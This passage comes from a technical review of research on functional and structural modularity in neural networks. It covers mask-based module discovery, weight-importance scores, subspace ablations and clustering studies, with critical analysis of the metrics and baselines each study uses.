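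They first train a network on the whole problem and freeze its weights. They then choose a target task, such as the addition examples from a mixture of addition and multiplication, and train a mask that decides which weights to keep. Each weight $i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$ and survives with probability $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. At each training step the algorithm draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

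$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

The method keeps the weight if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero. The random term makes the probability of keeping the weight exactly $\sigma(l_i)$, whatever the value of the constant $\tau$. Rounding $s_i$ to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of $s_i$ instead.

A penalty proportional to the sum of all the $l_i$ pushes every weight towards removal, and only weights needed for the target task withstand it. At the end, the weights with a survival probability above one half form the module. The strength of the penalty affects the module's size, because too weak a penalty leaves useless weights in and too strong a penalty removes useful ones.

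Csordás and colleagues used the masks to test for two properties. Specialisation means that a network uses different weights for different functions. Reuse means that it uses the same weights when it performs the same function twice.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected between them. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. They also measured overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number that either task uses. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so this figure could not exceed 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used every addition weight. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of specialisation here.

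When a feedforward network masked to keep only its addition weights received a multiplication problem, it tended to add. An LSTM (a type of recurrent network) tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that the two operations were more entangled in it.

The test for reuse required networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could in principle compute both. The table gives the accuracy on each sum after removing weights from the trained network. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

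| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All but those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Only those for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
| Feedforward | All but those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All but those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Only those for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
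| LSTM | All but those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, although they never had to do both sums at once. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, with the other pair set to zero, and an LSTM that received the pairs one after the other behaved the same way. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. A clean double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of the same mechanism.

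They report similar results on larger problems. Networks trained to follow text commands learned some weights that served only particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed all combinations. In image classifiers, they found sets of weights that mattered for a single class, and removing one sharply reduced accuracy on that class.

### Whether a mask finds a module or builds one

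In 2020, Ramanujan and co-authors used masks to show that a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contains a subnetwork that classifies ImageNet photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34. Choosing which weights to keep is thus a form of training. Even if a masked network adds well, the original network may not have had a module for addition, because the search for the mask may have assembled one.

One reply is that Csordás and colleagues used masks that can only keep or remove a weight, because intermediate values could rescale the weights and change the function that the network computes. This restriction rules out one way of building a new function, but it does not answer the objection, since the masks on random networks could also only keep or remove weights. A better reply is that the random network in the ImageNet example has about three times as many weights as the trained network it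 matches, and a small network offers far fewer subnetworks to choose from.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the module. Before masking, the LSTM computed both sums perfectly. Removing the module's weights reduced accuracy on $a+b$ to 2% but left accuracy on $c+d$ at 100%, so the network depended on these weights for only the first sum. If the search had assembled a new adder from weights that the LSTM did not use for $a+b$, removing them would have left $a+b$ intact. A random network cannot pass this test because it cannot compute the sums even before weights are removed.

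Removal works as a test only where the modules share no weights, as Csordás and colleagues note. The masks for addition and multiplication did share weights, so they are more open to the objection. Training the same masks on an untrained network of the same size would help test it. If they reached similar accuracy with a similar number of weights, the masks on the trained network would be weak evidence of what that network had learned.

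### Scoring every weight for every task

Scoring each weight directly removes the need to search for a mask. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, using MLPs with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. Each network received two seven-bit numbers $a$ and $b$ and was trained to output the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, with separate outputs for each result. They trained 30 networks per condition on 2,500 examples, with an L1 penalty of varying strength.

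The importance of weight $q$ for task $r$ is the average squared change in the task's outputs $f_r$ when that weight alone becomes zero:

$$S_{r,q} = \left\langle \lVert f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x)\rVert^2\right\rangle$$

This takes one ablation for each of the 194,700 weights. A cheaper version, the Taylor estimate, predicts the change from the slope of the output:

$$S_{r,q} \approx \theta_q^2 \left\langle \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_r(x)}{\partial \theta_q}\right\rVert^2\right\rangle$$

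where $\theta_q$ is the value of the weight. The estimate is accurate if the output changes in a straight line as the weight shrinks to zero.

For each task and each weight matrix, Shi and colleagues keep the weights whose scores are in the top quarter, provided that the score is also above a tiny minimum ($10^{-9}$). The kept weights form the task's mask. Let $V_{r,q}$ be the importance score relative to the size of the task's outputs, set to zero if the weight is outside the task's mask. The total importance of a weight is $a_q = \sum_r V_{r,q}$, and $p_{r,q} = V_{r,q}/a_q$ is the share that goes to task $r$. With five tasks, the weight's concentration is

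$$z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - \frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

This is 1 for a weight that matters to one task, 0.375 for a weight that matters equally to two, and 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five. The score of a weight matrix is the average concentration, in which important weights count more:

$$M = \frac{\sum_q a_q z_q}{\sum_q a_q}$$

With Taylor scores and no penalty, the median $M$ after training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three matrices that lead into the hidden layers. In the deepest of them, it rose to 0.883 with a penalty strength of 5 and 0.874 with a strength of 10. The first matrix remained much less specialised. These strengths are figure labels, and a label of 5 means a coefficient of 1 in the loss here but a coefficient of 5 in another experiment by Shi and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable.

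The increase with depth fits what Csordás and colleagues found about inputs and outputs. All five tasks share their inputs, but each has its own outputs. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one task's outputs, every weight into that neuron affects only that task. The specialisation may therefore spread backwards from the separate outputs. Training the same networks with shared outputs and an input that selects the task would test this.

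### How much of M comes from the top-quarter rule

Shi and colleagues never vary the quarter, but the size of the masks still changes. Without a penalty, each mask holds about a quarter of the weights, the share set by the rule. With a penalty strength of 5, the masks are much smaller. Only the minimum score can shrink them, so most weights must have scored almost nothing. In the most extreme case, one network's mask for $a(a+b)$ held only 1.1% of the weights.

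Mask size affects $M$ by itself. Suppose that each of the five masks picks a share $p$ of the weights at random and that all picked weights have equal scores. Then the formula for $M$ gives

$$M = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1-(1-p)^5}{p} - 1\right)$$

This is 0.51 when the masks hold a quarter of the weights, 0.88 when they hold 5%, and 0.98 when they hold 1%. Small masks rarely overlap, so they look specialised even if they have nothing to do with the tasks. Under the quarter rule, five masks must overlap, so with equal scores $M$ cannot exceed 0.75 however specialised the network is.

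The increase from 0.277 to 0.883 is therefore partly an effect of mask size, but random masks over all the weights are not quite the right baseline. In a sparse network, all five tasks draw on the same few surviving weights, so their masks overlap by chance more often. For example, if each task used a random half of the surviving weights, $M$ would be only 0.23, and a value of 0.88 would be strong evidence of specialisation. A fair baseline would shuffle each task's scores among the surviving weights of each matrix and recompute $M$. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the increase reflects specialisation.

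The unpenalised result is easier to interpret because its $M$ of 0.277 is well below the 0.51 for unrelated masks, and unequal scores would only raise the 0.51. Weights that matter to one task in these networks therefore tend to matter to the others too.

Other experiments in the paper do not depend on $M$. When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights in one task's mask, the network retained much of its accuracy on that task and did worse on the others. With a strength of 5, the mask was small, but accuracy on the chosen task stayed close to the full network's. The same pattern appeared with logical rules, with pairs of digit images, and in a small transformer.

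The size of this effect is hard to judge, because accuracy here is the share of output bits that are right, and guessing gets about half of them. In an experiment that gave one task five times the usual weight in the loss, the best conditions had a gap of 16 to 19 percentage points between a mask's accuracy on its own task and on the other four, with accuracy measured as a percentage of the full network's. If the full network gets 80% of the bits right, guessing already reaches 63% of its accuracy, so the gap could hardly exceed 37 points. Shi and colleagues also scored the weights and tested the masks on the same examples, which may make the masks look slightly better than they are.

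A more demanding test fed the output of one masked network into the next, without retraining. The result $a(a+b)$ can be computed by adding and then multiplying, or by adding $a^2$ to $ab$, and both routes worked. With penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both matched or exceeded the full network on this task. A subnetwork that still works on inputs from another subnetwork has a function of its own in a fairly strong sense. However, the full network was an imperfect standard, since its accuracy on this task was as low as 78% of the bits in one case.

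### Directions instead of neurons

If one neuron holds $a+b$ and another holds $a-b$, no choice of neurons or of their weights can isolate $a$ or $b$. Saha and colleagues therefore define modularity at three levels. Let $h$ be the list of activations in a layer, and let $z = Th$ be the same information in new coordinates. They divide $z$ into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder, and ask what kind of matrix $T$ is needed for the blocks to separate the tasks.

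- In unit modularity, $T$ only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- In orthogonal modularity, $T$ is a rotation, which can mix neurons but preserves all lengths and angles.
- In linear modularity, $T$ is any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. The ratio between its largest and smallest stretch is the condition number.

A rotation is enough to separate $a$ and $b$ in the neurons that hold $a+b$ and $a-b$, because the activity patterns for $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. It fails if one neuron holds $a+b$ and the other holds $b$, because the pattern for $a$ is then $(1,0)$ and the pattern for $b$ is $(1,1)$, at an angle of 45 degrees. A rotation that can remove $a$ completely must have the two neurons as its axes, and switching off the second neuron still leaves $b$ in the first. A linear map can separate the quantities exactly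 by using the first neuron minus the second as one coordinate and the second neuron as the other.

To find $T$ for recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train it together with a linear readout for each block, so that block A contains enough information to perform task A and block B enough for task B. To test the result, they run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, convert back to neurons and let the network continue. They summarise the damage with a double-dissociation index:

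$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(\text{drop on each block's own task}) - \max(\text{drop on the other task}),\; 0\bigr)$$

Here each drop is a loss of accuracy. The index uses the smaller of the two intended effects and the larger of the two side effects, so one selective lesion is not enough for a high score.

Of the eleven cognitive tasks that the 256-neuron networks perform, the two that share no computation are responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus neurons (a smooth version of ReLU), 74% of the neurons were specialised for one of these two tasks, meaning their activity varied much more during that task than during the other. In tanh networks, 30% were.

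| Way of choosing the blocks | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better choice of neurons in the tanh network raised the index only to 0.08. A response counts as correct if it falls within a fifth of the circle around the target, so a network that guesses scores about 20%. The intact networks score above 95%, so the highest index one could expect is about 0.75. After a linear map, the tanh network reaches 0.47, nearly two thirds of that.

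In the softplus row, the trained linear map scores 0.70 and the trained rotation scores 0.73. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must do at least as well as the best rotation. The training evidently did not find the best linear map, so both figures are better read as results of the search than as properties of the network.

### Whether the map could create the separation

A flexible enough map might separate anything, so the result needs controls. Saha and colleagues ran the most direct controls on different networks, which they trained on a task that Mante and co-authors devised in 2013. In this task, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determines which it should report. The learned linear maps had an average index of 0.26 over ten networks. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained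 on shuffled motion and colour targets averaged 0.01. No control map scored as high as the learned map for its network.

The maps trained on shuffled targets are a more informative control than the random maps because they went through the same training. The failure of the random maps is less surprising, since a random block of directions in a 256-dimensional space is unlikely to line up with anything the network uses.

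Neither control covers the networks behind the figures of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47. For those networks, the evidence against an artefact is that the method does not separate tasks whose computations overlap. The best linear map for the tanh networks has an index of 0.000 when one task contains the other's computation, and 0.002 when the two tasks share their core computation. A map that could separate any two tasks would have separated these too.

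The search favours separation in two ways. Every 100 training steps, it estimates how selectively the blocks affect the two tasks, and it keeps the version with the highest estimate. The index of 0.47 is also the best result over all the block sizes and limits on stretching that Saha and colleagues tried. Both choices raise the index somewhat, but they applied the same choices to the overlapping tasks and still found almost no separation.

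Some learned maps for image models had condition numbers around 10,000. Such a map can turn a barely visible variation in activity into a full coordinate, which makes the resulting "module" less meaningful than one that a rotation reveals. Saha and colleagues report that separation also occurred with much smaller condition numbers.

The modules also leave out some of the activity that the tasks depend on. In the motion and colour networks, removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance level, and accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the remainder, which was meant to belong to neither task, reduced accuracy on both by about 15 points. The network therefore has separate directions for the two kinds of evidence but also relies on activity that both tasks share.

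### What retrieval can and cannot establish

Saha and colleagues state in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". However, their experiments on those models tested retrieval, without switching anything off. Retrieval here means using only one block of coordinates to find the stored examples whose activity is closest to that of a given example.

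For images, the training data were photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings, so that one block would capture the scene and the other the style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5 times as often as those in the style block. With a rotation, the ratios were 7 for style and 2.6 for content. With a reordering of the coordinates, they were close to 1, which means no separation. Maps trained on random labels also gave ratios near 1. Most other architectures behaved like Swin-Base, but the ResNets showed little separation of style under any map.

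These results show that the information is present in separable directions, but not that the model uses those directions. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variance in its kind of evidence, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The claims about content, style, syntax and semantics rest only on evidence that the information is present, and the paper making them names behavioural tests as the next step.

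The failure of reordering is also less informative about transformers than about recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues averaged the activations of the language models' penultimate layer over the words of a text. If these activations come from the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, there was little reason to expect any single coordinate to specialise in syntax or meaning. In a tanh network, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a natural set of axes, so it is informative that the two tasks do not align with them.

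### The choice of basis also affects the weight graph

A measure computed from the weights depends on the axes in the same way. For example, a small linear network can pass two inputs $a$ and $b$ through to its outputs using one hidden neuron for $a+b$ and another for $a-b$. Its first-layer weights then all have an absolute value of 1, and its second-layer weights all have an absolute value of 0.5. The weight graph's second eigenvalue is 1, and no division into two clusters has an n-cut below 1, so by this measure the network has no modules.

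Replacing the two hidden neurons with their sum and their difference, and adjusting the output weights to match, leaves one neuron carrying only $a$ and the other only $b$. The outputs don't change, but the n-cut drops to 0. In a linear network both descriptions are equally valid, so a high n-cut can hide a perfect separation. In a tanh network, this replacement would change what the network computes, so the n-cut stays high even if ablating directions separates the two tasks cleanly.

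## Whether structural modules match functional ones

Although a tangled weight graph can hide separate jobs, anyone who hopes to understand a network by cutting up its wiring depends on the reverse inference, from separate wiring to separate jobs. That inference takes four steps:

1. The wiring splits into groups that keep most of their connection weight inside.
2. Little signal therefore crosses from one group to another.
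3. Each group therefore computes its results on its own.
4. Each group therefore has a job that a person can name.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Ordinary networks already have trouble at the first step, since even in a pruned digit classifier about three quarters of the average cluster's connection weight goes to other clusters. But a penalty or a rule can make the wiring split much more cleanly, so the later steps still need testing.

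### From few connections to little signal

Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two modules, so its wiring was modular by construction and the only question was whether its function was too. Each module had 100 neurons, all connected to one another, and read one digit, as in the parity task. The modules were joined by a chosen fraction $p$ of the possible connections, with the same number in each direction. The network had to report one digit if the parities matched and the other if they didn't. Each module had its own ten outputs, and the module with the largest single output gave the answer.

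The modularity score of this design follows from counting connections. A module of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ internal connections, counting each neuron's connection to itself. Another $pn^2$ connections run in each direction between the modules, so the total is $2n^2(1+p)$ and the share inside the modules is $1/(1+p)$. Each module sends half of all the connections and receives half, so random rewiring would leave ¼ + ¼ = ½ of them inside. Subtracting this from the actual share gives

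$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Q is 0 when $p$ is 1 and approaches 0.5 as $p$ falls to 0. Solving for $p$ gives $p = (1-2Q)/(1+2Q)$, which shows how many connections a given score corresponds to. The last column is for the smaller modules that Béna and Goodman used later.

| Q | Share of possible cross-connections | Connections each way, 100 neurons per module | Connections each way, 25 neurons per module |
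|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 17.6% | 1,765 | 110 |
| 0.40 | 11.1% | 1,111 | 69 |
| 0.49 | 1.0% | 101 | 6 |

This version of Q counts connections but ignores their strength. Training can strengthen the remaining connections between modules, so the modules may influence each other more than the score reflects.

Researchers have no standard way to measure how specialised a module is, so Béna and Goodman devised three measures and checked whether they agreed.

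- For the readout measure, they put a layer of only five neurons between each module and its outputs. After training they froze the network, retrained the last set of weights to recognise one particular digit, and recorded the accuracy. The narrow layer is essential, because a readout from the full module recognised digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random.
- For the mask measure, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognise one digit and counted how many of them lay in each module.
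- For the correlation measure, they took pairs of examples that share one digit but not the other, and computed how similar the module's activity was across the pair.

Each module's specialisation was measured as the difference between its scores on its own digit and on the other module's digit, divided by their sum. A module that scores equally on both digits gets 0, and a fully specialised one gets 1. The readout measure has a lower maximum because guessing gives 10% accuracy. A module with perfect accuracy on its own digit and chance accuracy on the other gets (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.82.

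The readout and correlation measures rose only when Q exceeded 0.49, at which point about 100 connections remain in each direction. The mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q passed 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which most studies of networks would count as clear community structure, the modules could show little or no specialisation.

Such a small number of connections can mix the functions because nothing limits the network to sending only the one bit that the task needs. Identifying one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so four connections that each switch between two clearly different values could transmit the whole digit. A hundred connections could transmit many times that much information. The loss depends only on the answer, and a module that receives both digits can compute the answer alone, so training does not push the network to withhold the extra information.

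The number of connections two modules need to exchange a task's signals doesn't grow with the size of the modules. Four connections in each direction give a Q of 0.4996 for modules of 100 neurons, and a Q even closer to 0.5 for larger ones. No fixed threshold on Q can therefore guarantee that little signal crosses a split. Comparing the number of signals the crossing connections can carry with the number the task needs is a better test than measuring the fraction of connections that cross.

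Béna and Goodman note that specialisation may have appeared only at extreme sparsity because their task required the modules to exchange just one bit. If the modules had to exchange more, the necessary messages might fill the channel between them sooner, and specialisation might appear at a lower Q. But a task that needs more exchange also makes it more useful for each module to encode the other's information. Béna and Goodman left this experiment to future work.

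### What makes modules specialise

In 2025, Béna and Goodman published a revised version of the study with smaller modules and many more conditions. They replaced the mask measure with a lesion test. They trained one new readout to recognise the digits from both modules together, then masked one module and measured how much worse the readout became on each digit. They also corrected every measure for chance. The result about Q still held, and the new experiments concern what does produce specialisation.

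Whether modules specialise depends partly on the environment. When the two digits often matched, the modules did not specialise, because the network could often infer one digit from the other. The modules specialised more when they read letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set. Learning to recognise one set of letters helps less with the other, so each module gains less from doing both jobs.

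Scarce resources also affect whether modules specialise. When each module sees only its own digit, it can get information about the other digit only through the cross-connections. The number of these connections was the main factor in specialisation, which agrees with the count of bits above. When both modules see both digits, module size matters most, because a module specialises when it has too few neurons to recognise both digits by itself. This suggests that large networks with spare capacity have little pressure to divide their work, though the evidence comes from networks with two small modules.

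Specialisation scores test only for the divisions of work that the experimenter thought of, so they missed how some networks divided theirs. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding module needs information about both digits, so it counts as unspecialised, even though the two modules do different jobs.

Specialisation also changed between time steps, although the wiring stayed the same. In networks with separate inputs and a shared output, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections. It kept falling when the images were noisy and each step brought new information. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times, and a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to represent the other module's digit. A fixed partition of the weights cannot describe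 a module whose function changes over time.

These results should be read cautiously because the measures mostly locate information, and a module can contain information about the other digit without using it. The lesion test has this weakness too, because it measures the damage through a new readout rather than the network's own output. Some modules that count as mixed may therefore process only one digit while carrying unused information about the other. Still, the three measures give similar curves, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

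### From little signal to separate computation

Tomoda and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, forcing two groups of neurons in a recurrent network to share little information and then examining how the wiring changed. They used a second network to estimate the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much one group's activity can be used to infer the other's. They trained the main network to solve its task while keeping this estimate low.

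One task was to remember two independent on/off values, each with its own input pulses and output. All 20 networks learned the task in each condition, with and without the mutual-information penalty. Without the penalty, most neurons responded to both values, so the independence of the task's parts was not enough to make the networks keep them separate. Functional modularity, measured by computing Q from the correlations between neurons' activities instead of from the weights, was −0.016 without the penalty and 0.299 with it.

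Structural modules matched functional ones only loosely. The table gives the average scores for both tasks. The second task was to separate the sum of two chaotic signals into its components.

| Task and training | Q from activity correlations | Q from recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Signal separation, with penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation, with penalty but no L2 term | 0.380 | 0.013 |

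In the last row, the two groups behaved about as separately as before, but about 49% of the total weight ran between them, assuming the groups had similar totals. That is almost the same as in a network with no division. Weights between groups can have little effect, because their contributions can cancel or arrive at neurons that barely respond to them. An L2 term shrinks weights that the task does not need, which may explain why the division shows up in the weights only when that term is present.

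Q from correlations and Q from weights are on different scales, so the two columns can't be compared directly, and a functional Q of 0.375 against a structural Q of 0.088 doesn't mean that function was four times as modular as structure. The signal-separation networks also had gates (extra sets of weights that control what the network remembers), and their structural score used only one of their three recurrent weight matrices.

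Tomoda and colleagues also found that the functional score rose within the first 300 training steps of the memory task, while the structural score climbed more slowly. They suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the wiring to reorganise. However, one would expect this order because the penalty acts on activity and only indirectly on the pattern of weights. The memory-task curves also average only the ten runs that developed a clear structure, so they leave out runs where it never followed.

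In the other ten runs, the structural score stayed below 0.1. In the one such run shown in detail, the second group of neurons handled both memory values, and the first had lost most of its connections. The idle group produced little but noise, so its activity revealed almost nothing about the working group, which satisfied the penalty. Two parts that exchange no information may therefore do different jobs, or one may do all the work while the other does nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires testing what each part contributes.

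### Testing the clusters of ordinary networks

Hod and colleagues ran such tests on clusters in ordinary image classifiers, from MLPs and small CNNs trained on digits to large networks trained on ImageNet. They clustered the neurons by weights or by activation correlations, either across the whole network or one layer at a time. They then split each cluster by layer, reasoning that different depths represent different things. For each piece, they drew 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

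Two of their tests switched off a piece of the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The overall loss shows how important the piece is, and the range of losses across classes shows whether it matters for some classes in particular. The other two tests used feature visualisation, which searches for the input image that most strongly excites a group of neurons. High excitation suggests that the neurons respond to related features, since a single image can drive them all. If the network also confidently assigns that image to a class, the piece may be tied to that class.

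To combine the results for all $n$ pieces of a network, Hod and colleagues converted each piece's rank among its random groups to a percentile $p_i$, where a low value means that the piece stands out. They then computed the Fisher statistic:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

With 19 random groups, a piece can rank in any of 20 places, with percentiles from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05. If each place is equally likely, as expected by chance, $-\log p$ averages 0.98. A piece in first place adds 3.69 to the sum and a piece in last place adds only 0.03, so a few high-ranking pieces can raise the statistic a lot, while low-ranking ones hardly lower it.

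The effect measure compares sizes instead of ranks. If $x$ is the score of a piece and $\mu$ is the average score of its random groups, the effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over the pieces. Negative values of $x$ are set to zero. The measure runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference.

The Fisher statistic can be above chance while the effect measure is below it. For VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, with clusters from the weights of the whole network, the Fisher statistic for lost accuracy was 1.50 and the effect measure was 0.68. Suppose, for example, that half of the pieces cause twice the accuracy loss of the average random group and rank first, and the other half cause no loss and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then about 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is the average of 1.33 and 0, or 0.67. Hod and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this kind of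 split, and count the high Fisher statistic as a positive result because it shows that the method found some important groups.

The effect measure also understates how much clusters matter when the damage varies a lot between them. In the example, the clusters cause the same average damage as the random groups, yet the score is 0.67 instead of 1, because a cluster that causes twice the damage raises the score by less than a cluster that causes none lowers it. Values below 1 are therefore weak evidence that a typical cluster matters less than a random group.

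The table gives results for clusters derived from the whole network's weights. Each cell shows the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure.

| Network | Accuracy lost | Range across classes | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
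| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | – |

Every network had more highly important pieces than expected by chance. In VGG-16, removing a piece reduced accuracy by roughly 50% more than removing a random group did. The visualisation results were also statistically significant for every network except the small CNN, though the effects were small. An effect measure of 1.06 means the best image excited a piece about 13% more strongly than it would a random group.

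The pieces were seldom tied to particular classes. In VGG-16 the Fisher statistic for the range across classes was 0.49, well below chance, so removing a piece hurt performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. The VGG networks on CIFAR-10 are an exception, with a statistic of 2.12. Their effect measure of 0.41 suggests that a minority of the pieces caused the high statistic. The lack of class-specific pieces is unsurprising in most layers of an image classifier, because edges and textures help to recognise many classes.

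Clusters derived from weights did about as well as those derived from activations. When both methods clustered the whole network, weights gave the higher Fisher statistic for lost accuracy in four of the five networks tested. Activations were clearly better only on the visualisation score for CIFAR-10, at 2.34 against 1.46. Hod and colleagues found the similar results somewhat unexpected, since the weight graph uses no information about how the network runs.

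### What the lesions leave open

These results only partly support the last step of the inference. A group that scores well on visualisation contains neurons that respond to a common image, but the score does not show what they respond to. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify which sub-task a group performs or how groups relate to each other.

The tests also don't examine whether a group works independently. Removing a group may do a lot of damage because every other part depends on it, which would make it important but not separate. The pieces are also not modules in the sense of the weight graph, because neurons in the same layer of an MLP or CNN share no connections, so a piece within one layer has no internal weight. Its neurons are grouped together because they connect to similar neurons in the neighbouring layers. They would naturally respond to similar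 things for that reason, whether or not the whole cluster is cut off from the rest of the network.

Neurons with similar partners may also be copies of one another. A group of copies would be coherent, because one image excites them all, and important, because removing the group removes every copy at once. Hod and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. First, activation correlations should find copies better than weights do, yet clusters based on correlations were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies, did at least as well on many of the tests. But the results printed for these unregularised networks are identical for the lesion and visualisation tests, down to the standard errors. At least one set is probably a copying mistake, so the second argument is weak until someone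 repeats the tests.

The study's clearest match between wiring and function comes from MLPs that had to add two digits placed side by side. Almost every cluster in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image, a function that a person can name, while random groups of neurons were much less selective. This is also the easiest case, because first-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels. A weight graph that includes the pixels shows which half each neuron reads, so the clustering only has to group neurons by half. In deeper layers, the wiring shows less directly what a neuron responds to.

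### Clustering by weights against clustering by use

Training the same architecture with and without a structural penalty directly tests whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, did this with a small CNN that ends in three hidden layers of 512 neurons and classifies photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. They compared ordinary training, training with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability penalty, and their own method, which routes each image through part of a layer instead of acting on the weights.

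In the routed version, the researchers divided a layer into four modules and kept only the module with the strongest response on for each image. Two added loss terms, neither of which uses the class labels, reward a clear winner for each image and even use of the modules over a batch of images. The researchers then measured how much information the strongest module carries about the image's class, which is at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ with four modules.

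They also ran a lesion test. They assigned each class to the module that won most often on its images, switched off one module at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's own classes with the drop on all others. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points for the second and third hidden layers.

| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Gap, second layer | Gap, third layer |
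|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Routing | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 | 18.2 |

The clustered network is barely more specialised than the ordinary one when measured by class information, while routing raises the figure by a factor of 18. Golechha and colleagues likewise found that their clustered models did not specialise more by task. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same routed module about three times as often as expected by chance, so some of the modules handle recognisably related classes.

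The lesion test gives a different picture. The ordinary network has a gap of 10.6 points in the second layer, although its "modules" are arbitrary blocks of neurons. A class belongs to the block that responds to it most strongly, so removing that block naturally hurts the class more than removing another. The fair baseline is therefore the ordinary network and not zero. Measured against it, routing adds nothing in the second layer and about 11 points in the third, while the clusterability penalty roughly doubles the gap in both layers. (The paper prints the ordinary network's third-layer gap as 0.77, but the losses it lists, 19.90 and 13.13 points, differ by 6.77.)

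The clustered network has larger gaps, but its classes are split very unevenly among modules. In its third layer, one module owns 86 of the 100 classes and the other three own 4, 8 and 2. Removing one of the small modules lowers accuracy by 38 to 50 points on its own classes and by 8 to 12 on others, so the penalty may have produced a few specialized modules alongside one that handles nearly everything. All the lesion results come from a single training run, and two of the modules own only two or three classes, so the gaps could change considerably with another seed.

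The comparison of class information also favours routing, because the routing loss in effect increases the information that the winning module carries about the image, including its class. The clustered network was not trained to do this. Still, the experiment shows that a network with unconstrained weights can develop modules with recognisable themes, and that concentrating the weights inside groups is not enough to produce them.

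Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the routing loss but left all the modules on. The winning module still carried information about the class. When they kept only the winner for each image at test time, the network did worse than one trained with only the winner active, because its modules had come to depend on each other. A module can therefore have an identifiable function without being able to perform it alone, so finding that function does not establish the independence that the earlier steps of the inference assume.

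### Structure as a screen

A structural split may still be useful as a hint about where to look. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to find groups that deserve closer study. It can find these candidates from the weights alone, without data, which helps when nobody knows which inputs would reveal a function.

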